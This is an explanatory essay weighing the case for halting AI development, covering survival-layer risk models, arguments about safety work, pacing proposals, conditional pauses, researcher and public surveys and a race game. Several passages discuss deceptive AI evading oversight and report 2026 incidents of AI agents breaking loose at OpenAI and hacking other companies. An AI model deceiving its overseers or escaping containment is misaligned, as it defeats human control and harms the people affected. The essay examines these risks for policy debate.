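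The weakest part of this argument is the claim that advanced AI is necessary. Its supporters say that AI could quickly do work that might otherwise take scientists millennia, but in their own scenario humanity has another 100,000 years. People might also use narrower AI systems that pose no danger of extinction. And someone who doesn't think humanity has to spread through space may consider those years of ordinary human life a very good outcome compared with everyone dying this century.

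Even if the argument succeeds, it counts against a permanent ban and not against waiting. In another invented example, building superintelligence now has an 80% chance of going well, and waiting would raise that to 95%. If a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, waiting is still better as long as the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 16%. Longtermists who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how likely it is to end.

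### Whether the belief would justify violence

Some readers of Coxon's thread thought that anyone who sincerely believed in the danger would be bombing data centres. Critics use the same idea to object to the case for a halt. They say that if AI is about to kill everyone, the argument justifies violence against the people building it, and since such violence is plainly wrong, the argument must be flawed.

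The objection wrongly assumes that a good enough goal justifies any means, which hardly anybody believes. You can think that a surgeon could save five patients with the organs of one healthy visitor and still be certain that the surgeon must not kill the visitor. Believing that AI development is extremely dangerous doesn't remove the rights of the people who work on it, or of the cleaners and security guards in their building.

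Violence would also be very unlikely to work. Many companies and governments are developing AI, so destroying one data centre would leave the rest running. A halt depends on rival governments trusting one another and on the public supporting a treaty, and an attack in its name would damage both. The attacker might also be wrong about the danger, as someone who puts the risk at 20% ought to admit. If everyone who feared a catastrophe felt free to attack the people they blamed, there would be a great deal of violence over false fears. People who think a ban would lead to tyranny, for example, would feel free to attack its supporters.

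State enforcement differs from private violence, although it can also involve force. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, but many people took this as a call for violence. Laws against tax evasion also ultimately depend on force, since people who refuse to pay or cooperate can go to prison, but supporting those laws isn't the same as encouraging people to attack tax evaders.

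That doesn't make every use of force by a state acceptable. Druzin and colleagues describe the UN Human Rights Committee's test for whether a state has taken life arbitrarily. The killing must have a legal basis, be proportionate to its aim, and be necessary because no less harmful means would do. A private bomber has no legal basis, while a government enforcing a treaty might have one but would still have to try inspections, negotiation and sanctions first. An airstrike on a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

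The objection does succeed against someone who thinks that lowering the risk of extinction outweighs every other moral consideration, because that person has only practical reasons to rule out violence. The same reasoning leads people to give in to Pascal's mugger, which is a good reason to reject that view. A person can reject it, keep their estimate of the danger, and campaign for a halt by lawful means.

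## Whether anything short of a halt can lower the risk enough

Defenders of a halt have to show that nothing milder would lower the risk enough. To judge that claim, it helps to list the ways humanity might survive advanced AI and ask how much each one contributes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- The science is too hard, so nobody can build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity (a technical limit).
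- People could build such AI, but they agree on a lasting ban.
- People build it, but its goals give it no reason to destroy them (alignment).
- People build it and its goals are dangerous, but they can always detect and disable it in time (oversight).

The three philosophers compare these to slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of one another. Each slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if the holes line up, so humanity survives if any one layer holds. The chance of disaster is then

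t × b × a × o,

where the letters stand for the chances that the technical limit, the ban, alignment and oversight fail. Each is a conditional probability. For example, o is the chance that oversight fails if the other three layers have already failed.

Cappelen and colleagues' definition of disaster includes extinction, a drastic fall in the human population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which AI leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. Because this definition is broad and they look ahead a few thousand years, their totals should be higher than a forecast that everyone dies this century. The table shows some of their examples.

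| | Chance a technical limit holds | Chance a ban holds | Chance alignment holds | Chance oversight holds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

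These characters are invented, and Cappelen and colleagues don't say which of them is right. They do reject the strong optimist, because they see serious obstacles to every layer, and they put the risk at 5% or more. A lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a technical limit or a ban will prevent dangerous AI must also give a more than 75% chance that, if it is built anyway, alignment or oversight will prevent a catastrophe.

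### How much each layer is worth

The pessimist gives each of the four layers a 90% chance of failing. Suppose campaigners make a ban a little more likely, lowering its chance of failing to 80%. The total risk falls from 0.9⁴, about 66%, to 0.8 × 0.9³, about 58%. If alignment researchers made the same progress on their layer, the risk would also fall to 58%, because it doesn't matter which layer improves. So the pessimist has equally good reason to support a ban and to support alignment research.

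The total risk falls by the same proportion as a layer's chance of failing. If alignment had a 20% chance of failing, cutting that to 10% would halve the total risk. Cutting a ban's chance of failing from 90% to 80% would reduce the total by only a ninth.

The same formula can show what "enough" would require. Suppose the goal is a total risk of 5%, and each of the four layers starts with a 90% chance of failing. Nobody can change the technical limit, which depends on the science, but people can work on the other three layers.

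| Layers that people improve | Highest chance of failing that each can have |
|---|---|
| The ban alone | 7% |
| Alignment and oversight | 25% |
| The ban, alignment and oversight | 38% |

A ban would need a 93% chance of lasting if nothing else improved. Working on all three requires the least from each, since each could then fail more than a third of the time.

Someone can still hold that nothing short of a halt is enough. If alignment and oversight are almost certain to fail whatever anyone does, their probabilities of failure, a and o, are both close to 1. The total risk is then roughly t × b, and only a ban can lower it.

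Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to expect alignment to fail. Companies want AI workers that advance one firm's interests against another's, which means designing systems to take sides in human conflicts. Almost any goal requires resources that people also want, and people will try to keep control of AI systems that might do better without humans. Even harmless indifference wouldn't last, because if a superintelligence ignored humanity and flew off into space, its makers would build a more useful one.

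Cappelen and colleagues' main objection to oversight is that small risks add up. Every safeguard depends on a person or a device that can fail, and an oversight system with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has about a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. But the same arithmetic applies to a ban with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapsing, and they admit that none of the accident-driven restrictions they discuss has shaped a technology for anything like a thousand years. Over ten years, either system would have only about a 1% chance of failing. Oversight that couldn't protect humanity for millennia might therefore be good enough for a decade while researchers look for something better, provided AI doesn't become too capable to oversee during that time.

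### When one layer changes another

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each one is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But it is a mistake to assume that improving one layer leaves the others unchanged.

One layer sometimes makes another more likely to work. Safety research takes time, and Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives this as the basic reason to hold back AI's capabilities. A ban that collapsed after 20 years would count as a failed layer in the framework, but researchers would have had 20 years to work on safety. If the pessimist is certain that any ban will eventually fail, but thinks the delay would cut alignment's chance of failing from 90% to 60%, the total risk would be about 49% instead of 66%.

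Safety layers can also fail together. An AI that deceived researchers about its goals would probably deceive its overseers as well, so oversight may be weakest when humanity needs it most. Someone who judges oversight by how well it works on ordinary models will then underestimate o, the chance that oversight fails.

One layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops AI development. By 2040, companies have built a system that gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

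The ban fan in the table, who gives a ban a 30% chance and alignment a 20% chance, has reason to take this seriously. Suppose research raises the chance of alignment to 30%. If the chance of a ban stays the same, the total risk falls from 48% to 42%. If the research makes AI look so safe that the chance of a ban falls to 20%, the risk stays at 48%, and if it falls to 10%, the risk rises to 54%. This effect matters much less for the pessimist, who thought a ban was unlikely anyway. Even if the same ten-point gain in alignment removed all chance of a ban, the pessimist's total risk would fall slightly, from 66% to 65%.

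Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who are relying on a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one. Such people might also prefer laws that make companies pay for harm after it happens over licences that prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues don't say that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since one accident might do little to bring about a ban. Car crashes, for example, kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned cars in response.

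The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that people can learn from an accident that kills nobody. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for proposing a slowdown, but it did not lead to a ban.

### A climb to Armageddon

Two of the same philosophers, with Josh Dever, take this worry much further. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her get higher first. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, and if she falls later, she may die, so you shouldn't give her the chalk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that AI safety work may be like chalk. Their argument has four premises:

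1. AI will at some point suffer a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't do the safety work. The argument is about averages, so it allows for an occasional mild fall from high up or a bad one from low down. It also doesn't count against most ordinary precautions, since sterilising a surgeon's instruments, for example, doesn't help the instruments become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, and find it "somewhat disturbing" that it is so hard to refute.

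Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows, perhaps with help from AI itself. Cappelen and colleagues reply that near-perfect control is far harder to achieve than damage, just as hitting the bullseye is harder than hitting the wall. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, a brief lapse could be enough for a serious failure, and a later lapse would be worse. These are good reasons to expect such a failure eventually, but they fall well short of showing that one is certain.

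Others reject the second premise and propose limiting the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think this will face the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. They concede that the right equipment could help. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so the climb might be safer overall.

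A third reply is that the argument puts too much weight on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be much bigger, but you should clearly still save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI is less predictable than this terrorist. Losing the village might put the town on its guard, and if AI seems safe, it may attract more money, which would bring the final disaster sooner. They admit that the question gets complicated here.

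This third reply concerns the weakest part of the argument, because an early failure makes the world safer only if people respond to it well. In an invented example, AI has a 50% chance of eventually killing everyone. Without safety work, a smaller disaster happens first and has a 10% chance of causing a permanent halt, so the risk of extinction is 0.9 × 50% = 45%. Safety work that prevents the smaller disaster also prevents that halt, so it has to bring the later risk below 45% to be worthwhile. That doesn't seem very hard. If the smaller disaster had a 60% chance of causing a halt, safety work would have to bring the risk below 20%, which is much harder. Both thresholds leave out the deaths from the smaller disaster, which are a further reason to prevent it.

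The argument that safety work helps companies build more powerful AI gives only limited support to a halt. A permanent ban would avoid this problem, but a pause would not if researchers spent it on safety work and then built something more powerful. Reformers can also use the argument to judge a measure by whether it helps companies build more powerful AI. A technique that makes models more reliable, and therefore more profitable, may well do so, while a legal limit on the speed of development does not.

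### Building it carefully

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, unlike those who thought of building it as rolling dice with fixed odds. In his view, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

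He also hopes that one careful company can improve the others. When new employees join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose success also speeds up the whole field.

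Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. He also thinks people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His opposition to a halt therefore depends partly on his optimism about alignment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees that carelessness can make AI much more dangerous, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei's examples show that careful developers can reduce the risk from models they still understand better than the models understand them, but not that the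 same care would work on a system far more intelligent than its makers.

Defenders of a halt, such as MIRI, say that no known method short of a halt would lower the risk enough. Some people hope to hand control to AI systems that turn out to be good rulers. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this plan handoverism. He thinks most AI companies know it is a bad solution but have nothing better. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

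This is a strong objection to building superintelligence soon, but a weaker one to regulation, because a regulator could also refuse to let anyone build it. Alex Amadori of ControlAI objected to an earlier policy essay by Amodei, arguing that the world needs to restrict the *development* of powerful AI, not just its release. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection by letting the government block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. But an American law would still leave other countries free to continue.

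In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and asks who would decide the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, and also a reason to want strong laws, the part of reform that doesn't depend on trusting Amodei.

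### Whether a short delay would be enough

Amodei used to oppose slowing down. In his September essay, he says the 2023 proposals to slow down made little sense because nobody could explain what to do with the extra time. In his view, models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, so he expects a lot from an extra year or two.

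Karnofsky (2023), however, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, and gave this as one of his reasons for wanting a pause. Amodei's argument also fits a pause better than he allows. If researchers have years of work to do on today's models, they don't need more powerful ones in the meantime.

One of his proposals is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build its successors. He suggests that the law start with perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days on its own. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the idea but doubts that it would slow AI development enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's median estimates of the delay it would cause.

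| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for a 90-day waiting period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. They are very uncertain, but they suggest that it would provide less than half an extra year. A six-week delay to a single pretraining run, while other research continued, would gain only two or three days. Amodei's plan also includes wider limits on the pace of development, but he would need much stricter rules to get the time he says researchers need.

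Lifland believes researchers need many years rather than one or two. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Alongside a pause, he supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes.

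Häggström is harsher. After Amodei's September essay, he compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thought the right response was to stop the car, while Amodei wanted to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that his figure of 50 was too generous to Amodei and that 85 would be more accurate. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing the ability to stop its AI, waiting 14 days each time would delay that moment by 84 days, and Häggström suspects that six generations is an overestimate.

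His comparison shows why even a slow approach can be reckless when nobody knows where the edge is. But whether to stay parked depends on how soon the fog will lift, just as the case for a halt depends on how long it would last. Slowing down could also help if it left enough time to see the edge and brake, but the estimates in the table suggest that 14 days would not be enough.

### Pausing when danger appears

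Supporters of a conditional pause want to pause AI development when they see danger approaching. They argue that a later pause gives researchers more advanced models to study, and that people will accept a longer one once they can see the danger. In 2023, this looked like a promising compromise. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, would have chosen a global pause if everyone had shared his views. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people built such AI soon.

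He was much less sure about the partial pauses that governments might actually adopt, partly because AI might advance very fast once they ended, a risk Bostrom also lists. He thought responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop under certain conditions, could win support even from people who considered the danger from AI small or remote. He still wanted regulation, which he expected to be stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves.

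In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that good enough policies "could dramatically reduce risk", perhaps by a factor of ten. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, so that companies could either manage the danger or stop. He worried mainly about whether companies would adopt good policies and carry them out.

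One reader replied to Christiano that a tenfold reduction was hard to believe, because even if the tests worked almost perfectly, they would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most. The reader doubted that a strong international treaty would do much better, and estimated that it would cut the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. The reader withdrew that estimate in March 2026, but it shows that pessimism about alignment can count against a treaty as well as against milder measures, because any pause has to be long if alignment is very hard.

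By then Anthropic had given up its own version of the idea. In February 2026 it published a revised policy (Anthropic 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the revision replaced the old policy's simple trigger for stopping with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

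Christiano's claim was about good policies that companies actually follow, so Anthropic's decision doesn't refute it, but it does confirm his main worry. A company is most likely to abandon a voluntary pledge when its competitors are moving fast, which is also when the pledge matters most. A law that bound every American company would remove the excuse of domestic competition, but not of foreign competition.

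The trigger is also a problem, because evidence of misalignment may be too ambiguous to persuade a company to pause. A model that attacks the wrong target during a test might have dangerous goals, or its instructions might have been badly written. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a similar problem with a different kind of conditional pause, in which a company's promise depends on how its rivals will behave. He argues that persuading companies to make such promises isn't necessarily easier than persuading them to pause outright, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies don't tend to do.

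Defenders of a halt add that the evidence may come too late. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the board game Go, within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. If general intelligence advanced as quickly, there would be little time between the first clear warning and a system nobody could stop. But Go is a single game with a clear winner, and general-purpose models have improved over several years in public view.

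The events of 2026 support both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They started hacking other companies in July, and OpenAI gave only a partial account, at the end of that month. In August, outsiders learned that things had been much worse than the company had first implied. Christiano was right that warning signs would appear while AI was still too weak to cause a catastrophe. But a conditional pause would have required someone to notice in May and tell the regulator, and a two-month delay might be fatal with a faster-moving system.

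### Recovering from mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and they would rather prepare for a wide range of failures than try to prevent one particular disaster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or a breakthrough in alignment. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt a new technology even when it works.

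They prefer a policy of resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. They would protect the targets of an attack as well as restrict the tools. For example, email filters can stop fraudulent messages whether or not AI wrote them, and better defences against pandemics would also help against natural diseases. They also recommend methods that engineers already use on other unreliable systems, such as giving each program access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and building in ways to shut it down. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few developers, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

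Many security specialists would tighten this kind of oversight. Dinaburg regarded the incidents of 2026 as mostly failures of ordinary security. If he is right, the incidents are good evidence for reform, because companies already know how to isolate a test system properly and a law could require them to do it. These measures also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which is that a policy should do some good even if the risk is negligible.

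Resilience depends on people surviving a failure and learning from it. People made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and changing the next design, but nobody could investigate a failure that killed everyone. Defenders of a halt therefore say there may be no second try. This objection doesn't weaken the case for resilience against fraud or smaller attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI spreads too slowly to gain that much power before people notice. That answer is less reassuring now that AI companies use their own models to speed up research, which they can do inside their own data centres without waiting for hospitals, banks or factories to adopt anything.

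Reformers can reply that by then people will have had many tries with weaker systems and learned from each failure. Some of those lessons should be useful, especially the ones about careless companies and badly designed tests. But a weak system that hides its goals will probably get caught, while a much stronger one might not, and researchers can't safely check beforehand whether methods that work on weak systems will work on much stronger ones. This is the best argument for the fourth premise. It supports stopping before anyone builds a system that could overpower its makers, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether the stop has to come now.

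## What people who believe in the risk recommend, and why some keep building

Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 to start a non-profit that warns about AI. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Yet Axios reports that the plan his group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026 would only delay superintelligence until 2040. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance lower, at about 50%, but wants a pause now.

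People who believe in the risk don't broadly agree that AI development should halt. This makes it harder to argue that a halt is the only rational response, because we would expect most believers to support one if their belief required it. Their disagreement doesn't prove that a halt is wrong, since a whole field can be mistaken about what its beliefs imply, especially when many of its members earn their living from the work.

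### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

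AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and posted the report in 2026. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Some of the apparent sharp rise from the earlier median of 5% may come from the wording, because AI Impacts asks about extinction in several different ways. Alexander adds that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

People who want more safety research can hold almost any view about a halt, so a question about speed is more useful here. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier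 development. But that figure combines slowing and stopping, and people who fear extinction disagree mostly about which of the two to choose.

People who worry about extinction may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a response rate of 15% for 2023 and describes the group's efforts to reduce this bias. The bias can be large. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, three times the researchers' figure.

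A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from the usual one about researchers fixated on extinction. AI Impacts reports that only about 4% of the people invited took part. Even if the answers are representative, they are compatible with survey estimates of extinction risk, because a researcher could put extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which she sees every week.

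### Two public statements

The clearest demand for a halt from a large group is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. The signatories include Des Browne, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning.

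Employees of the AI companies asked for much less in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that there is a real risk of AI advancing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

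People could sign the open letter for very different reasons, some of which Mowshowitz collects in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI signatory wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown in which progress would still be much faster than it is today. Mowshowitz admires the wording because it let all these people sign.

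Nate Soares thought the letter played down the danger. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. The comparison is fair about the danger, but a city can close a bridge by itself, and the signatories' main complaint is that nobody can halt AI development alone.

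The letter is also weak evidence of what employees who didn't sign think. Shortly after it came out, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The others may have disagreed with it, worried about their jobs or never seen it.

### What the public wants

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This result is hard to compare with the researchers' estimates because "somewhat likely" could mean anything from 10% to 60%.

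CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. A month later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

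Coxon's thread seems to have changed these opinions less than its huge audience might suggest. The Pew Research Center had already found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, though the two polls weren't identical. Support is higher for particular safeguards. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% backed a guaranteed off switch, though someone could want one because they expect AI development to continue.

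### The same fear, different advice

The table compares six people who think AI might kill everyone. Their risk estimates cover different outcomes and time periods, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Person | Estimated risk | Recommendation | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | Delay superintelligence to 2040 | Non-profit |
| David Krueger | More likely than not, unless governments change course | International ban, with the chip supply chain dismantled | University and campaign group |
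| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Pause now | Non-profit |
| Drake Thomas | About 40% | Build the means to slow down, then use the time for safety | Anthropic |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% within ten years | Conditional pauses that governments make mandatory (his 2023 proposal) | Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | No figure | Agreements on pace, perhaps a temporary ban | Left Anthropic |

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving says his 50% estimate isn't meant to be precise. Researchers still disagree about several of the most basic questions in AI safety, and he wants to act before they agree because he doesn't expect that to happen until it is too late to change course. He would like governments to build defences on their own, pause for a few months before especially dangerous training runs, and work towards a longer international pause. He accepts that stopping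 has drawbacks but thinks they are bearable, because people have barely begun to use existing models. He expects them to keep finding new uses for years even if companies trained nothing new.

That is a useful answer to the worry that a halt would do too much economic damage, but it doesn't address the case of Bostrom's heart patient, who needs a cure that today's models may never find.

Thomas signed the July letter and still works at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes him giving a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse, and another 30% chance of a future far short of what a wiser civilisation could have had. Thomas wants slower development to give researchers time to learn to see what is happening inside models, outside auditors time to practise, and AI systems time to do much of the alignment research. The last of these requires capable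 AI, which may be one reason he prefers slowing down to stopping.

Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Common Dreams, he said he found its efforts earnest. He left because he had come to think no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

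A higher estimate of the risk needn't lead to a more drastic recommendation. Kokotajlo is the most pessimistic of the six but proposes something milder than Krueger does. Their advice depends on how they judge the other premises, such as whether governments would agree to stop and what researchers could do with the time gained. All six chose to speak publicly, so their views can't show what believers in general think.

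### Whether they mean it

When Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, many people assumed he had a commercial motive, and some critics called his post calculated fear marketing. Axios noted that Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

A critic who says that AI builders "can't mean it" when they warn of catastrophe might be accusing them of lying about their beliefs, or of failing to act on beliefs they sincerely hold. Many builders would reply to both charges that they would stop if everyone did, but that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

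Alexander has good evidence against the charge of lying. Researchers with no company to promote are about as worried as those who have one. Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI existed and eight years before he founded Anthropic. He didn't work in technology then, so his concern is unlikely to have begun as marketing. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

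Some people also risked or gave up money when they spoke out. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon, who left before his shares vested, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also claimed in his thread, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints, that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press.

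People who gave up money to leave showed that they were sincere, but their leaving is weaker evidence about the colleagues who stayed. Amodei's record is better evidence of his own sincerity. A sincere warning can still be good for business, and a company may choose when to give one. But the claim that executives invented the danger to raise the share price doesn't fit what they said before they had shares to sell.

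Ball thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He can therefore accept that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and still think they are wrong. He also complains that journalists hardly questioned where the warnings came from, and that the panic began with a 27-year-old junior researcher.

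Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody is. But his argument is less convincing against academics who have no product to sell, unless they too have accepted the industry's story, which someone would have to show. Either way, Ball is disputing whether the risk is real, not what people who believe in it should do.

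The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. A smoker can be certain that cigarettes may kill her and still light another one, without secretly thinking they are harmless. Similarly, some researchers may believe their work endangers everyone, suspect that they ought to leave, and stay because the job is interesting and very well paid. They would be sincere about the risk but wrong to stay. They would also have a strong motive to believe that leaving makes no difference, so they have reason to check that belief more carefully than most.

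If the third explanation is right, and builders would stop if others did, they should welcome rules that make everyone stop. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, seems to pass this test. He wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Anthropic said in June 2026 that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). Signing a letter takes little effort, however, and a better test will be whether the companies support binding limits once a legislature is about to pass some.

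Unlike Gao, Amodei opposes a general halt even if everyone joins, because he thinks careful people can build AI safely. Critics who want to show that he is wrong have to argue against that belief, because his continuing to build AI shows only that he acts on it.

### A race between two companies

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense for a company to halt alone. Two companies, A and B, can each race or halt. Each result is scored out of 100 from one company's point of view, combining the chance that everyone survives with how well that company does if they do.

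| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A gets 99, B gets 99 | A gets 88, B gets 97 |
| **A races** | A gets 97, B gets 88 | A gets 90, B gets 90 |

A does better by halting if B halts (99 versus 97) and by racing if B races (90 versus 88), and the same is true for B. The companies could therefore both halt or both race, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

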